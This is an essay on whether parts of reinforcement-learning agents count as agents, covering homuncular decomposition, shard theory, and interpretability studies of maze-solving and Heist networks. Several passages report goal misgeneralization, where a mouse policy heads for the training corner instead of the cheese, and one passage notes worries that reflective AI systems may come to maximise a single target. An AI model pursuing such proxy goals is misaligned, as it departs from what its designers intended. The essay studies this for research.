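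Figdor's main example is the drift-diffusion model of choosing between two options. Noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the choice follows. In the simplest version, with evidence drifting at rate *v*, noise of size *σ* and thresholds at distance *b* on either side, the probability of a correct choice is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv/\sigma^2}}$$

If *v* and *σ* are both 1, doubling the threshold from 0.5 to 1 raises accuracy from 73% to 88% and makes the average decision take about three times as long. Researchers have applied the model to people and to fruit flies, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would fit the flies. Researchers could test part of a network in the same way, and the model might or might not fit.

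The philosopher Peter Hacker and the neuroscientist Max Bennett object that psychological words make sense only when applied to whole creatures. Dennett replies that the parts have only diluted versions of the capacities these words describe. Figdor thinks the capacities don't need to be diluted, and would use the mathematical model to decide whether a part has them. But no equation for goals is as widely accepted as the one for rotation, so anyone who calls part of a network an agent needs some other standard.

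### When does calling a part an agent earn its keep?

Dennett's own standard is predictive: something has a belief if we can successfully use the attribution to predict what it does. By itself this is too generous, because "it wants to fall" predicts the path of a stone. The goal should have to predict better than a plain description does. We can measure the improvement over a series of actions as

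$$\text{gain} = \sum_t \ln \frac{P_{\text{goal}}(a_t)}{P_{\text{plain}}(a_t)}$$

Suppose the plain description of a worker is "moves toward its target". In an open room, this predicts the same steps as "is trying to reach its target", so the gain is zero no matter how long anyone watches. At a wall, the goal description might give a sidestep a probability of 0.9 and the plain one 0.1, which adds about 2.2 to the gain. Someone could add a rule about walls to the plain description, so a fair comparison uses obstacles that nobody had in mind when writing either description.

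An engineered part can be described by its design, without reference to goals or beliefs. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, argues that disputes about homunculi depend on how predictions from goals and beliefs relate to predictions from design. Nobody wrote a design for the parts of a monolithic network, so a description of them without goals or beliefs has to come from studying the mechanism.

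The attributed goal must also predict what the part does when researchers intervene. Reward hiding allows an unusually clean test because it separates the part's goal from the whole agent's. If researchers order the worker to an empty corner and it walks to the green square instead, it was pursuing the whole agent's goal. If it goes to the corner, they still have to block its path to rule out a fixed response to the order.

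Finally, researchers must be able to distinguish the part from the rest of the agent. One test, based on near-decomposability, is that disturbances inside the part should affect the rest of the agent mainly through the part's output. A stricter test is to attach the part to a different manager and see whether it still does its job. The part doesn't need its own weights. SOL's options share nearly all their weights, but an input selects which option is running, and researchers can change that input.

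#### A worker that works

A trained worker in a manager-and-worker agent does well on all three counts. The manager's orders predict where the worker goes, even when going there doesn't help the whole agent, and the designers know exactly what passes between the two. However, the worker may not adapt once training ends. The lower levels of Dayan and Hinton's system store values for the moves in each location. If a wall were added after learning stopped, a sub-manager could keep walking into it, although it could have learned a way around during training.

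#### An option that has taken over

If an option has collapsed into running for the entire episode, the description "it is trying to reach the green square" may predict its behaviour very well, and may continue to do so however many corridors are blocked. But the same description fits the whole robot equally well. The option has all the abilities that the division into options was supposed to explain, which makes it the kind of homunculus that Dennett warned about.

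An option that has shrunk to a single step fails for a different reason. It picks one action and returns control, so it cannot try another route, and describing that action fully describes what the option does. When options have become copies of one another, swapping two of them changes nothing, so there is no basis for attributing different goals to them.

#### A module that changes jobs

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model's modules are easy to identify because each has its own weights, but labeling one of them the worker doesn't reliably predict what it will hold. That module held little of the developing solution in Sudoku but most of the route in mazes, so someone who relied on the label would have been wrong about one of the two tasks. Each module was shown to hold information the model needed, but neither was shown to pursue a goal.

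A part can still count as an agent if its job changes. A feudal sub-manager sometimes goes north and sometimes south, but the orders it receives predict which. A part can also keep the same goal while its usefulness to the whole changes, as when SOL's selector used the health option to build up a beginner's character. Before calling a part unstable, researchers should check whether its own goal changed or only how the rest of the agent used it.

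### The case against undesigned agents

Critics of explanations that divide a mind into smaller agents can point out that many of these engineered parts did not become agents, even though their designers gave them boundaries, names and jobs. There is presumably more reason to doubt that parts formed without this help are agents.

The argument is weak if it rests only on a count of failures. Researchers may have studied collapse so closely because it is a nuisance, and several of the failures came from faulty learning rules. The argument is stronger if it rests on what the successful parts had in common. Workers in feudal agents have their own rewards and receive limited information. Collapsed options and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's modules had no rewards of their own, and neither do the parts of a monolithic network. Smolensky writes in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that a network's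 hidden units are never "told" what their values should be, even during training.

This comparison isn't decisive either, because a critic's estimates can act like a local reward, but only while the subgoal helps the whole agent. Such a signal is enough to produce a useful skill, but it is poorly suited to producing a part that pursues its own goal even when doing so doesn't help the whole agent.

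In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still accepts dividing a mind into ever simpler homunculi but regrets calling them a committee. On his revised view, neurons compete for energy and influence, whereas a computer gives its circuits enough power regardless of how they perform. If a part must have needs to be an agent, most engineered modules don't qualify.

Option-critic comes a little closer to the competition Dennett describes, because its options in effect compete for practice, often until one gets all of it. Dennett adds that neurons still cooperate, unlike cancer cells, so the competition would also need something that keeps the losers alive and useful.

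### The case for functions without boundaries

Defenders can reply that homuncular decomposition divides up functions, not hardware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, functionalism holds that something is a thought or a desire because of its role in the system, not its material. A failed module then refutes only the claim that this module performs this function. The function may be spread across several modules, or one module may perform several functions at different times.

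This defence predates the evidence. Dennett warned in *Brainstorms* against expecting the parts of an AI program to match the parts of a brain, and compared such programs to orreries, clockwork models of the solar system whose gears correspond to nothing in the sky. The evidence also supports the defence in at least one case, where a plain network contained steerable subgoals even though the engineered selector attached to a similar network collapsed when it was trained together with that network.

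Not every version of the theory can use this defence. Lycan holds that the homunculi occupy real levels of nature, so each has a physical structure as well as a function. Johnson objects that a functional breakdown doesn't have to follow physical parts. For example, "carrier of hereditary information", "gene" and "stretch of DNA" all describe the same thing, rather than a whole and its smaller parts. Johnson treats matching functions to physical parts as a separate step, which can fail even if the functional account is correct. Lycan's version is more vulnerable if the proposed boundaries between homunculi don't match physical ones, but it also makes bolder predictions.

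A theory of functions without boundaries could fit any system. Every robot that solves the key-and-door task fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the square. If doing these three things is enough to have three functions, a lookup table that solves the task has them too, and no experiment could count against the decomposition.

### What would count against it?

A functional decomposition is testable if it predicts that researchers can disturb one function without disturbing the others. They would have to test each function separately. For example, a robot that can't find the key will never open the door, so the test of door-opening should start with the robot already holding the key.

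Suppose an undisturbed robot succeeds 95% of the time at each job. These invented results show what two different robots might do when researchers disrupt the best candidate for each function:

| What researchers disrupt | Key-fetching, robot A | Door-opening, robot A | Key-fetching, robot B | Door-opening, robot B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate for key-fetching | 12% | 91% | 40% | 43% |
| Candidate for door-opening | 89% | 15% | 42% | 39% |

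Robot A's results support the decomposition even if its two functions share weights. Robot B's results count against these candidates. A defender may propose others, such as a direction in the network's activity or a pattern that lasts several steps, but they have to work on levels that weren't used to choose them and outperform random disruptions of the same size. If enough candidates fail these tests, "the functions are somewhere else" is no longer a good explanation.

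Another test is to change the colour of every key. A robot with one key-fetching function should need to learn the new colour only once, so after learning it in mazes with one door, it should also recognise the keys in mazes with two. If it has to learn the colour again in each type of maze, it probably has several separate habits that an observer has given one name.

The decomposition would also fail as an explanation if the supposed parts were not simpler than the whole. Researchers could look for the smallest piece of the network that can still fetch keys. If that piece included nearly the whole network, calling it a key-fetcher would only rename the network. Sober and Figdor would allow a part to have the same ability as the whole, but would still want a mechanism or mathematical model that explained the ability.

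A defender who accepts such tests has an empirical theory, and robot A is an example of what success would look like. But even robot A would have two separable functions, not necessarily two agents, because nobody has yet tested its key-fetcher by blocking its usual route.

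## What does the evidence mean for shard theory?

Shard theory claims less about the parts of a mind than homuncular decomposition does, because it doesn't treat them as agents. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who started the research programme, set the theory out in September 2022. They describe a shard as a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain contexts, determined by past rewards. Their example is a baby who tastes juice. The sweetness acts as a reward and strengthens whatever computations led to the juice. The baby ends up with a "juice shard", which makes it reach for juice mainly in situations like those where it drank juice before.

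A sceptical appraisal later that year divided the theory into nine theses, which *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists. The first is that agents are well described as collections of shards. The second is that shards mostly concern things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, rather than raw sensations or the reward itself. The third is that active shards "bid" for plans. Bidding is a metaphor for a learned effect on planning. If remembering the taste of juice has tended to produce plans that ended in juice, training makes that memory more likely to come up when juice is available.

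Other theses about how shards develop are that the reward function is a poor description of what the trained agent aims at, that goal-directed shards gradually take control, and that an agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences but relatively little on its architecture. The remaining theses are about human psychology and about using rewards to give AI systems good values.

Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard, no procedure for finding one in a network, and no account of how shards' bids combine into an action.

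### How shards differ from subagents

By default, shards don't plan. The juice shard affects a planner the whole agent shares, whereas a subagent would work out its own route to the juice. Turner said he didn't want readers to think the theory posits "a bunch of homunculi". Though he said he was relatively ignorant about advanced shards, he guessed that even the most advanced ones would lack private world models, meaning models a shard could consult more or less separately from the rest of the agent.

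According to *Shard Theory*, an online topic page, shards in large networks could be sophisticated enough to be modeled as negotiating with one another. Negotiation usually requires some prediction of what the other side will do, so such a shard would be hard to distinguish from a subagent.

Kaj Sotala, who had written about human minds as collections of subagents, questioned Turner's distinction. People recall bad events more easily when they are upset, so each emotional state may come with its own picture of the world. Sotala also cited a proposal by the neuroscientists Shadlen and Shohamy that people choose between an apple and a chocolate bar, for example, by retrieving memories of each. Separate brain networks store these memories and have to take turns passing on information. On this view, the memory that licking juice tasted sweet is a miniature world model, because it predicts the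 result of an action, and it is also at least part of a shard. The memories that prompt a child to say "thank you" form a different model, which contains nothing about juice.

Sotala's own subagents didn't all plan either. Some were habitual and mostly carried out strategies that rewards had strengthened. They sent competing bids to a mechanism that picked a winner, partly based on past success. Sotala later drifted towards words like "parts" and "subsystems", so some of the disagreement is about terminology.

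The substantive, rather than verbal, question is whether an agent can use what it learns in one context in another. Suppose the key-and-door robot discovers, while fetching a key, that a corridor is now blocked. If its parts share a world model, it should also avoid that corridor on its way to the green square. It might walk into the same dead end again if each part has its own model. Researchers could check that this test works by building one modular agent whose parts share a map and another whose parts each keep their own.

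### A mouse that learned two destinations

Turner regards a study of a maze-solving network as evidence that real networks develop several shards. The network was one of 15 that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It controlled a mouse that earned 10 points for reaching cheese, which during training was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right of the maze. The network had 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights, and its input was a small image of the whole maze.

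When the cheese was not in the top right corner, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" predicted the outcome 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which eliminated almost two fifths of the errors.

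This doesn't by itself show that the network has two separate influences. An agent with one fixed objective that valued both places, and valued them less the further away they were, would also choose differently in different mazes. But the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. An agent that weighed the cheese against the effort of getting there shouldn't be drawn to cheese just behind a wall if the walk takes 20 steps. Mini and colleagues concluded that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, the kind of trigger shard theory predicts. They found mostly the same pattern in more than a dozen of the other networks.

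#### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, activity is divided into 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers identified by eye 11 channels whose activity marked the location of the cheese, then replaced that activity with activity from other mazes. The most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, by marking where the cheese is.

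Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often drew the mouse towards the corresponding spot. To measure this control, the researchers took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target:

$$\bar{p} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \right)^{1/n}$$

Averaged over all targets in 13 × 13 mazes, the probability of taking each step along the path to the target was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. If every step of a ten-step path had these probabilities, the mouse would walk the whole path without a wrong move only 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have ways of tracking the cheese besides these channels.

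Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to choose the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector, both effects appeared. This is some evidence that researchers can change the two tendencies separately.

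#### Information or attraction?

The 11 channels may only encode where the cheese is, as a map would, without contributing to the mouse's attraction to it. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A network with a single planner and a single objective would also change course if researchers edited its map.

To isolate an attraction, researchers would have to leave the network's representation of the cheese's location intact and change only how much it affects the mouse's behavior. For example, an intervention might make the mouse walk past the cheese while a probe could still read the cheese's position from later layers. The published experiments show that the mouse's pursuit of cheese depends on context, and that researchers can redirect it by intervening inside the network. They don't show what makes the pursuit stronger in one context than another.

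### What later studies found

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many of its channels have a simple meaning, such as "go up" or "go left". When the cheese is in the region used for training, these directions lead to it, but when it is elsewhere, they often lead to the top right. The two destinations seem to share direction channels, so any separate influences must have at least partly combined before this layer. A single mechanism that had learned a poor stand-in for "where the cheese is" could produce the same result.

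*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studied a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, in a game with more goals. In the game, Heist, the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and opens the matching locks to reach a gem.

The network used the same channels for every target, rather than a separate group for each key, and varied their level of activity. As the agent walked towards a target, the average activity in these channels rose and fell in almost the same way whether the target was the gem or a key of any colour. The correlations averaged 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in the next.

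In a maze without locks, the agent chose the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose green first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it choose red 52% of the time. These shifts can take the network outside its normal range of activity, so they may not show how it usually picks a target.

Another experiment kept the activity within its normal range. Activity was strongly negative in areas the agent still had to visit, and it rose towards zero once the agent had collected what was there. When the researcher set an area's activity to zero before then, the agent avoided that area, although nothing blocked the way. This worked whichever key was there, and changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough.

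The result fits poorly with a simple version of shard theory in which each goal has its own set of channels, because the influence in this experiment is tied to a place on the map rather than to a kind of key. A defender could reply that a shard may be a level of activity in shared channels. But if any pattern can count as a shard, the theory predicts very little about the inside of a network. Heist also gives a network little reason to keep several influences active at once, because the order is fixed and only one key matters at a time. Most of the results come from a single saved version of one network.

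### Taking turns and adding up

Option-critic's collapses might seem to be bad news for shard theory, but options and shards affect behaviour differently. An option has sole control until it ends, while several shards can influence the same decision. A simple way to write this combined influence is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Bigl( \sum_i w_i(s)\, u_i(s, a) \Bigr)$$

where w_i(s) is how active influence i is in state s, and u_i(s, a) is how strongly it favours action a. This has the same form as the weighted product that Lee and colleagues use for subagents. Shard theory doesn't commit itself to this formula or any other.

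Suppose the key-and-door robot has to choose between three paths. The left one leads to the key, the right one leads to the door, and the middle one passes fairly close to both. With invented strengths for two fully active influences, the results are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the key influence | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Strength of the door influence | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Probability if a key option has sole control | 57% | 35% | 8% |
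| Probability if a door option has sole control | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Probability if the influences combine | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The middle path becomes the top choice only when the two influences combine. An options agent that alternated between the influences would take the middle path only 35% of the time.

This difference makes the collapse of options a weak test of shard theory. Options drift towards lasting a single step because they have a rule for ending, whereas shards don't have to hand over control. An option that the selector never picks also gets no training, whereas training adjusts every shard that contributes to an action. But one cause of collapse also applies to shards. Options can become copies of one another because they all learn from the same return, which doesn't reward them for staying different, and it doesn't reward shards for this either. Shards that are usually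 active together could therefore merge, while shards that are active in different contexts would be less likely to.

When an agent ends up using a single option, the outcome also resembles the thesis that goal-directed shards take control. Supporters give the example of a "be healthy" shard that keeps a person away from sweet shops, so that the sweets shard is rarely active and gets little reinforcement. If two shards start out equally strong and the agent follows each in proportion to the exponential of its strength, a lead of 2 reduces the weaker one's share from 50% to 12%, and a lead of 4 reduces it to about 2%. With both options and shards, the dominant one gains because the others are used less and so are trained less. But in option-critic this happens because the selector chooses among options, so it is no evidence that part of a plain network would learn to avoid contexts that activate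 competing parts.

Shards would be more like options if they competed for sole control. In the lamprey, a parasitic fish, brain regions for mating, fleeing and other behaviours send signals to the striatum, which lets the strongest signal through and holds back the others. This looks more like a selector choosing an option than like influences adding up, though one reader of Pope and Turner's work saw it as independent support for shard theory.

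HBS, the NetHack agent whose selector weighted five rewards at once, is a closer engineered analogue because it can pursue a mixture of goals. But the researchers chose the rewards by hand, and a separate controller set their weights, while shards are supposed to develop their own triggers through training. HBS also combines the rewards before they reach its low-level policy, so no part of that policy has to correspond to any one reward. Its success shows that mixing goals can be useful, but not that a network would keep those goals in separate parts.

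### One big circuit

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has tried to translate the theory into claims about networks. In his version, shards are loosely connected subnetworks that each produce a behaviour that earned reward in the past. A shard becomes active when the current situation resembles those in which its behaviour was rewarded, and active shards compete to determine the action.

Millidge describes two ways this could be wrong. The network might be one big circuit, so tightly connected that every reward slightly changes all of it and no part can be cleanly separated. Or it might use most of its computation to interpret the input and decide what the situation calls for, and then produce only that action. There might then be competing interpretations of the situation, but no competing behaviours.

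When Millidge wrote, hardly anyone had studied the internals of large networks trained by reinforcement learning. The evidence from other networks was mixed. In an image classifier, detectors for curves fed into detectors for fur and then for dogs, all closely intertwined. Some language models seemed to contain more independent circuits.

The Heist network seems to fit the input-side alternative best. A probe could identify the current target from the network's third convolutional layer with 99.3% accuracy. Near the end of the network, that accuracy fell to 76.8%, while accuracy for the direction of movement peaked at 67.3%. The network apparently selects a target and then computes how to reach it. The maze network gives shard theory more support, since visual closeness changes which destination the mouse pursues, but its two destinations also share direction channels in the final convolutional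 layer.

### Shards that are in no particular place

Another objection is that researchers are wrong to expect a shard to have a location. *Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues that shards leave imprints on a network through gradient descent, and that these imprints have no reason to gather in one place. It uses "shard" more broadly than Pope and Turner do, to include parts of the world as well as influences on decisions. It compares studying weights to studying a king's molecules, which reveal little about his relations with farmers and bandits.

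One reply to the post is that something can be spread across many neurons and still be separable. Suppose a network stores the strength of a key influence, *k*, and a door influence, *d*, in two neurons:

$$n_1 = \frac{k + d}{\sqrt{2}} \qquad n_2 = \frac{k - d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Switching off either neuron disturbs both influences, so a researcher who studied one neuron at a time would find the influences mixed together. But adding the two neurons' activities and dividing by √2 gives exactly *k*. The influences are completely separate in this basis, meaning this choice of directions along which to measure activity.

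Another reply is that the objection holds for weights but not for activity. If many later computations depend on whether the robot is in a "key" situation, they can all use one signal, which should be easier for a network than keeping many incomplete copies. The maze network is a mixed case. Its 11 channels are a small share of the layer, but they carry overlapping information, and cheese-tracking also happens elsewhere.

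The right basis may not exist in every network. The Heist study trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. The autoencoders reproduced the pattern of shared features at different levels rather than revealing a separate feature for each target. That doesn't rule out some other basis, but any proposed one should also predict the effects of interventions in new mazes.

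### Is it just a set of heuristics?

Some critics say shard theory restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics. Others say most of its true claims appeared earlier, in work on predictive processing in the brain and on minds with many parts.

The first charge is somewhat persuasive, because someone who thinks of the maze network as a set of heuristics would also expect it to learn "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right", since both earned reward in training. Turner replies that people who talk about heuristics usually mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory describes heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence.

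That suggests a way to tell the views apart. If shards work through a shared planner, strengthening one should change whole plans, including routes the agent never practised. Strengthening a shallow rule should change only the next step or two. After researchers edited only the first step, the Sokoban network completed a longer route, which is encouraging for shard theory. However, Taufeeque and colleagues found a planner that all the boxes share, not a set of influences that compete to direct it.

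### The thesis about architecture

The claim that values depend little on architecture looks weaker than the rest of the theory. In CoinRun, different inductive biases apparently led the actor and the critic to learn different stand-ins for the coin. The sceptical appraisal gave another example, in which small networks solved a modular arithmetic problem using three to five frequencies in one design and up to 50 in another. This example concerns methods of calculation, not values, but the method a network learns can affect what it does in new situations.

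The claim that the order of experience matters has more support. In policy necrosis, for example, a sub-policy's early mistakes can become permanent, although better exploration largely fixed the problem. Better training may therefore remove part of an agent's dependence on its history.

### Agents that reason in text

Many current language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to give a more direct view of competing influences. According to the main answer in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, shard theory describes current language models fairly well. They don't maximise any one thing or treat reward as their target. But the answer calls the theory dangerously incomplete, because more intelligent systems that reflect on their goals could start to do both.

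Shard theory partly anticipates this change, since it holds that goal-directed shards take control. Some supporters accept that many collections of shards would eventually behave as if they maximised a single quantity. Critics object that the theory explains too little about how this happens, which they consider the most interesting question.

Written reasoning could speed up the process. Once an agent has written "the deadline matters most", that sentence stays in its context and could keep activating some influences and suppressing others. Researchers could test this by changing the sentence and letting the agent continue. If the agent's later choices followed the new sentence, the text would be affecting them, but if they stayed the same, the text would be a poor guide to what caused them. Neither result would show whether the influences occupy separate parts of the network.

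### Predictions that differ

For the key-and-door robot, shards, subagents and one big circuit lead to different expectations:

| Experiment | Shards | Subagents that plan | One big circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress key-seeking | Robot ignores keys but can still use doors | Same as for shards | Both skills suffer |
| Disable the shared planner, then block the route to a key | No detour | Key-seeking part may still find a detour | No detour |
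| Block a corridor while the robot is fetching a key | Robot remembers this in other contexts | Robot may repeat the mistake in other contexts | Robot remembers this in other contexts |

The first experiment distinguishes shards from one big circuit, and the other two distinguish shards from subagents. All three assume that researchers can find the relevant activity, and engineered agents could show whether their methods are good enough to do so.

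A designer could build an agent with known shards by training a small network on each of several rewards, activating each network only in certain rooms, and adding their preferences together. A second agent would have a single objective chosen to produce nearly the same behaviour. Researchers would then train a separate monolithic network to imitate each agent, and examine both networks with the methods from the maze study. If the methods detected separate influences in both networks, they would be picking up a pattern in the behaviour rather than a division inside the network.

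The first agent could also test whether shards survive further training. Researchers could keep training it on the sum of its rewards while varying how often its small networks are active in the same rooms, much as the toy median problem varies the overlap between two groups of numbers. If the networks kept their separate functions when they were rarely active together and lost them as the overlap grew, that would support the idea that context keeps shards apart. If they lost those functions even with no overlap, shard theorists would need another explanation of how separate influences survive training.
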